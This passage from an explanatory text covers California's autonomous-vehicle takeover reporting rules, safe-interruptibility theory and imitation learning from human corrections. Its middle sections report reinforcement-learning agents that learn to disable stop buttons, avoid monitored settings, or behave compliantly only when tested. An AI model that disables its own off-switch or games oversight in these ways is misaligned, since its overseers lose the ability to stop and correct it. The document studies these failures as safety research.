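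Most of the companies' criticisms apply to rankings based on a single average, and have less force against a public list of takeovers that gives causes and locations and clearly defines what counts as a takeover. In 2020, Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive similarly called for standard rules on when drivers should take over and fuller descriptions of what the car had been doing.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

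Even a perfect list of takeovers would not show what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Waymo has tried to find out by replaying takeovers in a simulator. The car's log contains the car's position and speed and the movements of everything its sensors detected. Engineers start the simulation at the moment of the takeover, let the software continue driving, and check whether the simulated car hits anything.

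Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used this method on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a test driver on board. They counted 47 collisions and minor contacts. Eighteen happened on the road, and 29 happened only in the replays because a test driver had prevented them. In eight of the 47, an airbag went off or probably would have.

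Counting real crashes alone would therefore have missed more than half of the contacts. The replays also suggest that most takeovers did not prevent a contact. Takeovers prevented 29 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or one every 210,000 miles, while Waymo's California cars disengaged once every 13,219 miles in 2019. If the Phoenix cars disengaged about as often, roughly one disengagement in 16 prevented a contact. This estimate is rough because the roads differed and California's reporting rules did not apply in Arizona.

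A replay's accuracy depends on how well it models other road users. If a cyclist reacted to the test driver's braking, the replay has to simulate how that cyclist would have reacted had the car kept going, which nobody knows exactly. If simulated road users swerve or brake too quickly, the replay undercounts contacts. The company also runs the simulation itself, using logs that outsiders don't have.

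A learning system could use replays to label whether the driver prevented a crash or was being careful, which the takeover alone doesn't show. But a replay without a crash doesn't prove that the driver was wrong to step in, since a car can frighten a cyclist or block a junction without crashing.

Replays matter less once a company operates without test drivers, because nobody at the wheel interrupts the software's mistakes and actual crashes can be counted. California's new reporting rules do not require replay results.

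### The rules of 28 April 2026

The California DMV accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons, and replaced disengagement reporting with several narrower measures. Its memo to manufacturers, *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), sets out what each type of permit holder must submit.

| Event | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
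|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a system failure | Monthly | Not applicable | Quarterly, where a person must be ready to take over |
| Immobilised vehicle | Not applicable | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Mileage | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies must also report crashes and pass on police notices of traffic violations. They must now include deployed cars, which were exempt from disengagement reports, in most of these measures, so the new rules cover much more driving than the old ones.

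California's disengagement records now cover far fewer takeovers. A company reports a test driver's takeover only if it followed what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The term covers malfunctions and losses of performance that leave the software or hardware unable to handle its share of the driving reliably. Companies no longer report takeovers made as a precaution while the system appears to be working normally. The California DMV wants the data to reflect real performance problems rather than "conservative safety practices".

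Some takeovers are hard to classify under this rule. Suppose a car's sensors and computers all work, but the software misjudges the speed of an oncoming vehicle and begins to turn in front of it. The test driver brakes. Under the old definition, this was a disengagement because safety required the takeover. Under the new one, the classification depends on whether the company regards a single bad decision as a malfunction. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagement reports, but warned that the new term appeared "entirely subjective" and might be even more problematic than the old one.

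A company that wants a good record now has a reason to classify takeovers as precautions. Companies therefore still have an incentive to define events narrowly, and the public can no longer see the total number of takeovers from which they select the ones to report.

Immobilisation raises similar problems. A driverless car is immobilised when it stops in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person, either on the spot or remotely. SFMTA objected that an earlier draft let companies decide which lanes are "active", and that a car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for remote advice without being counted. According to the California State Assembly paper, the final definition still refers to an active travel lane, and it counts remote driving but not remote advice. A company can therefore keep a stop out of the figures by giving the car remote advice, even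 if sending a driver would clear the road sooner.

A braking event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. As SFMTA pointed out, the speed-limit condition excludes almost every street in San Francisco except the freeways, although most of California's automated driving had taken place in that city. If a robotaxi braked sharply for a child on a 25 mph street, the event would not be reported. SFMTA noted that hard braking can be a sign of excellent driving or of a failure to anticipate danger. A company that tuned its cars to stay below the threshold would reduce both kinds of hard braking, including the stops that prevent a collision.

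These incentives follow from the wording of the rules, and no company has yet been documented acting on them. Monthly reporting was due to begin on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. The California DMV memo gives deadlines for submitting the data but none for publishing it. In December 2025, SFMTA had listed a move away from public data among its concerns.

The new categories can miss mistakes like those that led the DMV to ban Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026. *California DMV boots Waymo robotaxis off state freeways after string of incidents* (Price, 2026) reported that the DMV called the cars an imminent hazard after they had repeatedly entered construction zones. If a deployed car drives into a construction zone and out again without a crash or an immobilising stop, the regular reports would include only its mileage. The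 DMV would have to learn of the mistake from a police notice, a complaint or the news. During testing with a driver, the same mistake would probably have led to a takeover.

### Remote assistance in driverless service

When a company removes the test driver, people can still help the car from a distance, in one of two roles that California distinguishes. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time, which is a takeover in the usual sense. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, such as a different route around an obstacle, while the software still controls the steering and brakes. People in both roles must be able to immobilise the car.

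Unlike a test driver, a remote assistant typically helps only when the car meets a situation it cannot handle, so the software must first detect that it is in difficulty. This works for a blocked lane but not for a mistake the software fails to detect, such as the misjudged gap in oncoming traffic. An attentive test driver could still catch that mistake, but a remote assistant called afterwards would be too late.

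Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. The cars eventually completed their trips, and Waymo later updated the software to handle such blackouts better. The paper presents the episode as an example of immobilisation, but under the new definition, a car that resumed its trip without anyone driving it might not count as immobilised, however long it blocked the road.

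Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. SFMTA had asked for monthly data on how often companies meet this standard, but the DMV's memo doesn't require that data or a count of how often remote assistants help the cars. Immobilisation reports must describe what people tried before someone drove or retrieved the car, so the reports include remote advice that failed. A company can report no immobilisations in a quarter however often its assistants helped its cars.

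## Training that ignores overrides

A designer can have a learning machine obey people's stops but learn nothing from them. This suits cases where the reward is right and the reason for the stop lies outside the task, as when the delivery robot's supervisor halts it to let pedestrians pass. California's new reporting rules similarly leave out precautionary takeovers, on the view that they reveal little about the software.

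The obvious ways to make training ignore overrides tend to fail. For example, deleting the interrupted steps from the training data can distort the rest, as El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the designer removes every step that leads to a certain place, the learner will treat that place as unreachable.

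*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) considers switching off learning while the robot is stopped. But the stop still shortens the run, so the robot collects more reward in runs where it happens to block the stop button. The paper also considers giving the robot extra reward to make up for what it loses. If the extra reward is too small, the robot still gains by preventing the stop, and if it is too large, the robot gains by getting itself stopped.

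### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. The world stays the same, and the training record looks as if the agent had decided to halt. In their notation, the agent executes action *a* in situation *s* with probability

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy it follows during an interruption, such as "halt" or "step away from the cliff". In the simplest case, I(s) is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 if not. θ is the probability that the agent obeys the press. If θ = 0.9 and someone has pressed the button, the robot halts nine times out of ten and otherwise follows its own policy.

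An agent is safely interruptible if it ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. This has to hold for any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy. To make it precise, Orseau and Armstrong take the history that the interrupted agent actually went through. At each time *t*, they compare the best value the agent could achieve from there without further interruptions, V\*, with the value its own policy would achieve, V^π. The difference must shrink to zero:

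V\*(history up to t) − V^π(history up to t) → 0

A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average difference shrink to zero. Both versions concern the long run, so they allow any amount of odd behaviour along the way.

The definition also requires θ to approach 1, so that the agent eventually obeys almost every press. It may have to start lower, which seems strange for an emergency stop. The reason is exploration. If the supervisor stopped the delivery robot at the same crossing on every run and the robot always obeyed, it would never find out what lies beyond the crossing. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is

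θ = 1 − c / log t

where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Few people would accept that in a real stop button. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such slow schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could use faster ones. In the fork example, the supervisor stops only half the runs on the short route. The robot can obey every stop and still learn from the other half.

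The proofs also assume that the world has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and that rewards are bounded. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Under these conditions, Orseau and Armstrong prove that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, is safely interruptible and that another, Sarsa, is not. In their counterexample, Sarsa learns to stay in a place where it earns 0.9 per step and nobody interrupts it, although it could earn 1 per step next door, where people can interrupt it.

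### Where the override enters the learning rule

Langlois and Everitt explain the difference with a more general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Langlois and Everitt add one component:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action *a* is executed in situation *s* when the agent's policy is π

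Without overrides, this is the policy's probability of choosing *a*. If the delivery robot always chooses "continue" at a crossing and the supervisor stops it half the time, P_A is one half for "continue" and one half for "halt". The component can depend on the entire policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act. The model also covers broken motors and errors from compressing a neural network to fit on a small computer.

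The algorithms they compare keep a table with one value, Q(s, a), for each action in each situation. After every step, the algorithm updates the entry for the executed action â:

Q(s, â) ← Q(s, â) + α × [target − Q(s, â)]

The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the target. The target is the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the next situation, *s′*. The algorithms differ only in how they calculate the value of *s′*.

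| Algorithm | Target | Effect of an override in the next situation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | None: uses the best available action |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's own policy | None: uses an action the agent would choose |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, â′), with â′ the action executed next | Enters the target: uses the person's action |

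Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa applied to a record that contains overrides. Virtual Sarsa changes the algorithm in the same way as "Safe Sarsa", Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version.

In Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, an override still affects which entry the algorithm updates. If the supervisor halts the robot at the crossing, the algorithm updates the entry for "halt" and leaves the one for "continue" alone. Overrides therefore change how often each entry gets updated, but not the value it approaches. Q-learning settles on values that satisfy

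Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where R is the average reward and E averages over the possible next situations. P_A appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution is the same as in a world without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove this for any kind of modification, provided that the agent keeps visiting every combination of situation and action.

### The delivery robot's choice

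To solve the fork example, suppose the supervisor makes the stops at a crossing on the short route and rewards are not discounted. At the crossing, "continue" leads to a reward of 10 and "halt" to 0.

Q-learning values the short route by the better of the two actions at the crossing, which gives 10. The long route is worth 6, so the robot takes the short one. Virtual Sarsa also arrives at 10, because the robot's own policy would continue. Empirical Sarsa averages over what actually happens:

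0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

This is less than 6, so the robot takes the long route.

If the fork also has a button that disables the stop for a penalty of 1, the robot can press it and then complete every run on the short route, for a total of 9. Under empirical Sarsa, 9 is higher than both 6 and 5, so the robot presses the button. Under Q-learning, pressing it would reduce the value from 10 to 9, so the robot does not press it.

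| Learner | Long route | Short route | Button, then short route | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or virtual Sarsa | 6 | 10 | 9 | Takes the short route |
| Empirical Sarsa | 6 | 5 | 9 | Presses the button |
| Q-learning that records the chosen action | 6 | 5 | 9 | Presses the button |

The last row shows how much the result depends on what the software records. If it records that the robot chose "continue" whenever the supervisor halted it, half of the entries for "continue" end in a reward of 0, so the value of continuing falls to 5 and Q-learning behaves like empirical Sarsa.

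A robot trained with Q-learning leaves the button alone only because pressing it lowers the robot's total reward. If pressing it didn't lower the reward, both options would be worth 10 and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties. If the robot had to press the button to reach a reward of 2 next to it, the robot would learn to press it. Q-learning removes the incentive to disable the stop but gives the robot no reason to keep the stop working. Other approaches try to supply such a reason, as in the off-switch game, where the agent is unsure what the person wants.

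An agent's stop mechanism has to be hard to disable, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build stop and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges.

### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" do not settle the matter

Textbooks divide these algorithms into on-policy and off-policy. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following, including its exploratory moves. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy while following another. Leike and colleagues used this distinction to explain why Sarsa adapts to overrides and Q-learning doesn't.

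Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since it evaluates the agent's current policy, but it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. It could also be called off-policy, because the executed actions come partly from the supervisor. The label depends on whether "the policy" means the agent's choices or what the machine did, the distinction Langlois and Everitt introduced. It is more useful to look at where the algorithm gets the next action in its target.

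Their analysis also separates two ways of avoiding overrides. An agent can steer towards situations where overrides are rarer, or it can choose an action that won't trigger an override in the current one. Empirical Sarsa gives the agent an incentive only for the first. At the fork, the robot avoids the crossing. If it ends up there anyway, it still chooses "continue", because the entry for that action records only what happens when the robot really continues. An algorithm that directly searches for the policy with the highest total reward gives the agent both incentives.

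### Results in the gridworlds

In the off-switch world of Leike and colleagues, an agent walks through a small warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On one square of a narrow corridor, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to a button. In the whisky world, the agent's goal is a gold coin worth 50 points. A bottle of whisky on the way gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random.

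The researchers trained two neural network agents. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not, but the researchers first had to make the software record the action that was executed instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. Rainbow drank the whisky, but learned to avoid it when trained with a Sarsa update.

They had made another change to Rainbow. Its standard version uses multi-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. With three steps, the target is

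r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ × max over a′ of Q(s₃, a′)

The rewards r₁ and r₂ depend on what the machine did next, including anything a person made it do, so the override still affects the target. At the fork, a two-step return would value the short route at 5. Leike and colleagues therefore used one-step returns, and report that with three-step returns the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Multi-step returns are a common option for faster learning, so a designer could lose safe interruptibility by turning them on.

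Langlois and Everitt ran four simpler learners in slightly altered versions of these worlds. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa disabled the switch and avoided the whisky, as did an evolution strategy, which tries out many policies and favours those with the highest total reward. Virtual Sarsa was less stable than the theory suggests. Late in training, individual runs alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. The researchers think this happened because they fixed the learning rate to speed up training, whereas the proof requires it to shrink.

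An experiment by Riedl and Harrison seems to contradict the proof. Their agent used ordinary Q-learning in a grid where one square gave 10 points per step and every other square took away 1. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the rewarding square. The agent never disabled the button if the presses began only after training, but if they happened during training, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return, earning 9,945 points out of a possible 9,967.

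A likely explanation is that the software treated being moved away as a result of the agent's own choice to stay on the square. That would make the interruption part of the world, as in the last row of the fork table. In that case the experiment shows how easily someone can apply Q-learning without meeting the theorem's conditions, and it doesn't refute the theorem.

Riedl and Harrison instead move the agent into a simulation when someone presses the button. The software disconnects the agent from its sensors and motors, and the agent carries on with its task and keeps earning reward in the simulation while a person can steer the real machine. The agent returns to the real world only after a frozen copy of its policy has brought the machine back to a rewarding place. In their grid, the agent earned the full 9,967 points and never disabled the button. When they skipped the step with the frozen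 copy in a variant of the grid, the agent disabled the button every time. The method needs a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality, which is easy to build for a grid but much harder for a delivery robot on a busy pavement. And if the task were easier in the simulation, the agent could earn more reward by getting itself interrupted.

### A task with a faulty reward

Langlois and Everitt also tested what happens when the reward is flawed. In a small task with three situations, the agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. It can then complete the task properly or exploit the flaw.

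| | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Aborting gives −3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation and forces it to abort if it exploits the flaw there. The best honest policy is to choose reality and complete the task, for a reward of 2.

The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to choose reality and try to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor made them abort. Both had started with the honest policy because of how the software broke ties, and training lowered their reward from about 2 to about −3. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploit the flaw there. Direct reward maximisation learned a policy that looks compliant when tested.

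Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of these agents despite their low scores, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong. This is a good argument during testing, when a forced abort does little harm. It is weaker for a robot among people, where a single attempt the supervisor fails to stop can injure someone.

### What the agent fails to learn

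An agent that ignores overrides keeps attempting whatever people stop. In the off-switch world, the interruptions are meant to prevent collisions with other warehouse workers, but the agent counts as behaving correctly if it keeps walking down the corridor. The delivery robot keeps taking the short route however often its supervisor halts it. It completes half the runs and averages 5, less than the 6 it could have had on the long route. If the supervisor leaves, nothing the robot has learned will make it pause at the crossing.

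The supervisor must therefore keep stopping the agent for as long as the danger lasts, which requires staying attentive. The operator in the Tempe crash did not stay attentive. To make the agent attempt dangerous actions less often, a designer has to let overrides affect learning in some way, for example as explicit penalties.

Interruptions can also lead the agent to overvalue an action. Suppose a van blocks the crossing half the time, the robot's sensors don't detect it, and the supervisor halts the robot whenever the van is there. The robot then completes only the runs in which the way is clear, so Q-learning values "continue" at 10, although half of the stopped attempts might have ended in a crash. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that the result of an action depends only on the situation the agent observes, but supervisors often step in because they have seen something the machine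 has not.

Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa also will not detect and avoid damage to themselves, as the whisky world shows. They also tested an extreme case in which the machine had three options, worth 1, 0 and −1, and a fault made it favour whichever options the policy selected least. Q-learning kept choosing the best option and averaged −0.46, while the evolution strategy mostly chose the worst and averaged 0.55. The designer can make Q-learning allow for such a fault by recording the chosen action, but only if the fault depends only on the policy's choice in the present situation.

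Planned stops are difficult too. If a warehouse shuts down its robots at 2 a.m. every night, a robot that acts as if no stop will ever come may start carrying a heavy load at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to prepare for the stop without resisting it, and suggest this may need a completely different solution.

A more basic objection is that an agent that ignores overrides usually earns less reward. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues redraw the modified-action model as a causal graph and find that an agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override mechanism. In the fork example, the robot that presses the button earns 9 per run, while the one that ignores the stops earns 5. Safe interruptibility thus depends on a blind spot in the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt accept this and recommend using such blind spots deliberately.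 But a planner that accurately predicted the results of its own choices, including stops, would press the button. Kenton and colleagues also question the reliability of the causal diagrams Langlois and Everitt use to describe incentives, though the convergence proofs don't rely on those diagrams.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that a capable planner can nevertheless have the weaker version of the property. Their idealised agent learns to act well in every deterministic world a computer could simulate, and it is safe because it treats the interruptions as its own actions, as Q-learning does. It is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent reward-maximiser must resist being shut down. No computer could run the agent, so the proof doesn't provide a design that could be built.

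### Several machines learning together

Machines that would each be safely interruptible alone can lose that property when they share a road. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he can no longer use them safely, even when there is snow on the road.

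The original definition doesn't cover Bob's car, which learns from interruptions that happen to another car. The definition also relies on a single optimal policy, but with several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require of each update that its probability, given the current value estimates, the situation and the actions, not depend on how often people interrupt. The agents must also still be able to explore everything.

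Q-learning meets this condition if every agent records the actions of all the others, but this quickly becomes impractical. Ten cars with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations of actions in every situation. The condition fails if each agent records only its own action. In one example, two agents earn a reward of 1 if they both choose 0 or both choose 1, but people often force the second agent to choose 1. The first agent then rarely earns the reward by choosing 0, and it cannot tell that the interruptions are the reason.

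The proposed remedy is a signal to every machine indicating whether any of them was interrupted during a step, so that they can all discard the data from interrupted steps. Discarding this data is safe under the model's assumption that the chance of an interruption depends only on the situation and the actions, not on what would have happened next. That assumption fails when the supervisor sees the van that the machine does not.

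### Neural networks and pretrained agents

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to tables, in which each value can change without affecting the others. Real robots use neural networks, where an update for one situation also shifts the estimates for similar ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues left networks to future work and warned that a network may overfit to the situations into which interruptions push the agent. They suggested training more often on examples recorded long after the last interruption. Rainbow's success in the off-switch world shows that a network can be safely interruptible, but that world was very small, and the training used one-step returns and a corrected record.

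Many modern systems use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and make actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses this kind of training when a fixed second policy sometimes replaces the agent's action. The replaced steps give the agent's policy no learning signal. If overrides replace 90% of the actions in some situation, the policy learns from only one visit in ten, so it can remain unreliable where overrides are most frequent.

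Ignoring overrides in training does not make a policy-gradient method safely interruptible. The method still learns from the steps before an override, and the returns for those steps reflect any reward lost because of the override. A2C learns this way, and it learned to press the button. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on their three-option problem. It behaved differently from all the other algorithms they tested, and they left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

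*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends both theoretical models to drones. Orseau and Armstrong's model treats each step's interruption as a separate decision, which poorly describes a pilot who takes over for half a minute. The drone model adds the probability that a supervisor returns control after a given number of steps, and records whether each executed action came from the agent or a particular supervisor. It also allows for policies with memory, which can respond to a past takeover in ways that the tables in the original proofs cannot represent.

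Research on language models uses "interruptible" in another sense. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests models that work through a problem at length before answering. When interrupted or given new information partway through, they can behave unpredictably and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), agents built on six language models carry out long tasks on websites while the user adds to, revises or withdraws part of the request. Even capable agents often continue with outdated assumptions.

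Both studies measure how well a model adapts after an interruption. Safe interruptibility concerns what the model learns, from interruptions during training, to do before it is interrupted. For example, a web agent could adapt perfectly to every changed request and still have learned to submit orders quickly, before the user can cancel them.

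## Imitating the human's correction

The most direct alternative to ignoring an override is to copy what the person did. This helps with behavioural cloning's known tendency for one error to lead to another.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy trained on demonstrations chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the human visited. Over a task of T steps, one might expect about εT mistakes. But after the first mistake, the machine may be in a situation that no demonstration covers and do badly for the rest of the task. That mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and can spoil up to T steps. If each step costs between 0 and 1, this gives the bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take as their starting point:

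cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

With ε = 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10 in a task of 100 steps and 40 in a task of 200 steps. This is a worst-case bound, but in some tasks the cost does grow this way.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects human labels in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
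2. Let the policy control the machine and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any available policy could achieve on the situations collected over all the rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If an expert driver can always undo a steering error at a cost of 3, then u = 3. With ε = 0.001 again, the middle term is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task. But if a wrong action can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation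 disappears. DAgger's guarantee is therefore useful only where an expert could recover from the machine's mistakes.

### Why taking the wheel is more practical

Step 3 is hard for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a robot arm acting 20 times a second produces 600 situations to label in a 30-second attempt. For each one, the expert has to work out the exact movement the arm should have made. For driving, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) points out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained learner gets into.

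People also control a car by noticing how it responds. If the software records the driver's steering without carrying it out, the driver doesn't get that feedback. Some versions of DAgger carry out the expert's action at random steps, but then the controls seem to lag, and people steer differently to compensate.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide who has control ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The driver takes the wheel when the car enters a situation they consider unsafe, steers back to safety without interference, and then returns control. The software adds only the steps under human control to the training data.

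Kelly and colleagues compared plain imitation, DAgger and HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. All three methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 human-labelled steps, then received five more rounds of about 2,000 each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned fastest and most steadily, judged by how often the car hit something or left the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the driver had control less often. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag made the driver's labels worse, but they did not test this separately. They also trained and tested the methods on a real car, with simulated obstacles.

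HG-DAgger gives up some of DAgger's coverage. DAgger's linear bound assumes labels for the situations the learner visits, but HG-DAgger has labels only where a person chose to step in. It also collects fewer labels as the policy improves, as happened in the final round of the driving test because the car had learned to avoid unsafe situations. Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

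### What to do with the rest of the record

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this can change the retrained policy so much that it makes different mistakes in different places. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), also trains on the robot's own steps but gives more weight to the takeovers.

Most of these methods minimise some version of the following loss function, which training makes as small as possible:

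L = −(1/N) × Σ wᵢ × log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

The sum runs over all N recorded steps. π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the executed action aᵢ in situation sᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of that step. If the policy assigns the person's action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the sum with a weight of 1 and 6.9 with a weight of 10. A larger weight therefore trains the network more strongly to copy that action. Mandlekar and colleagues replace the logarithm with the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, but the weights have the same effect.

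IWR weights the data so that takeovers make up half of the training signal, however rare they are. If takeovers are 5% of the data, each takeover step counts 95 ÷ 5 = 19 times as much as each non-takeover step.

Sirius, the deployment system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) present in *Robot Learning on the Job*, sorts the data more finely. It treats the last 15 steps before each takeover as a separate class, because the person presumably stepped in over something the robot had just done. Fifteen steps correspond to about two seconds, the average reaction time of their operator. The weight of each class is

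w = share the class should have ÷ share it actually has

Takeovers should get half of the total weight, and the steps before them should get none. Full demonstrations keep the share they have in the data, and the robot's other steps get the rest. The table applies each method to an invented data set, with the weights scaled to average 1 across all steps.

| Type of step | Share of data | Plain imitation | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
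|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | 20% | 1 | 4 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Human, during a takeover | 5% | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Robot, at other times, including after a takeover | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

IWR still trains the robot to copy the mistakes that led to the takeover, giving them the same weight as the robot's good steps. Sirius removes the mistakes that fall within the two-second window before the takeover.

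Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues with the skidding rally car, uses the same stretches of data in another way. It learns a value function and imposes three conditions on it:

- Where nobody intervened, the robot's action must have a value above some threshold B.
- Where the robot's actions led to a takeover, their value must be below B.
- During the takeover, the person's action must have a higher value than every alternative.

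The policy then chooses the action with the highest value. (Spencer and colleagues use costs instead of values, so their inequalities are reversed.) As *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method, the bad stretch begins shortly before the takeover and ends shortly before the person returns control, because the car is still in trouble for most of that time.

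The second condition in Expert Intervention Learning pushes the policy away from the steps before a takeover. Sirius can only stop copying those steps, because its weights are never negative. The first condition assumes that silence means approval, which becomes doubtful when supervisors stop paying attention. The third requires a comparison with every alternative action, and Mandlekar and colleagues note that the method works only with a limited set of separate actions, such as a few steering angles. A robot arm that can move by any amount in any direction has too many possible actions to compare this way.

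### How well the weighting works

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm that people controlled by moving a smartphone. One operator supervised the arm as it threaded a rod through a ring, and three supervised it as it loaded a coffee machine. The methods received about the same number of human-controlled steps.

| Training | Threading, success rate | Coffee machine, success rate |
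|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| All steps weighted equally | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Takeovers improved the policies more than the same amount of extra demonstration did, but only when the training data was weighted appropriately. When the researchers applied IWR to the data collected with HG-DAgger, it still reached 87.3% and 85.6%, so most of the difference came from how the methods used the data. The results for the coffee machine varied by about 10 percentage points either way, and the researchers reported the best version of each policy saved during training, which inflates the results for all the methods.

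Sirius improved on the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. It performed best when takeovers made up half of the weighted data. With a smaller share, the policy makes poor use of the takeovers, and with a larger one, it trains on too few kinds of situation. But each task had only one human operator, so the two-second window and the pattern of takeovers reflect that person's habits.

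Liu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method on the Sirius data, but it performed badly. The operator rescued every attempt that was going wrong, so all the recorded attempts ended in success and the value function had no failures to learn from. Weighted imitation avoids this problem because it does not estimate how an attempt would have ended.

### Corrections in large robot models

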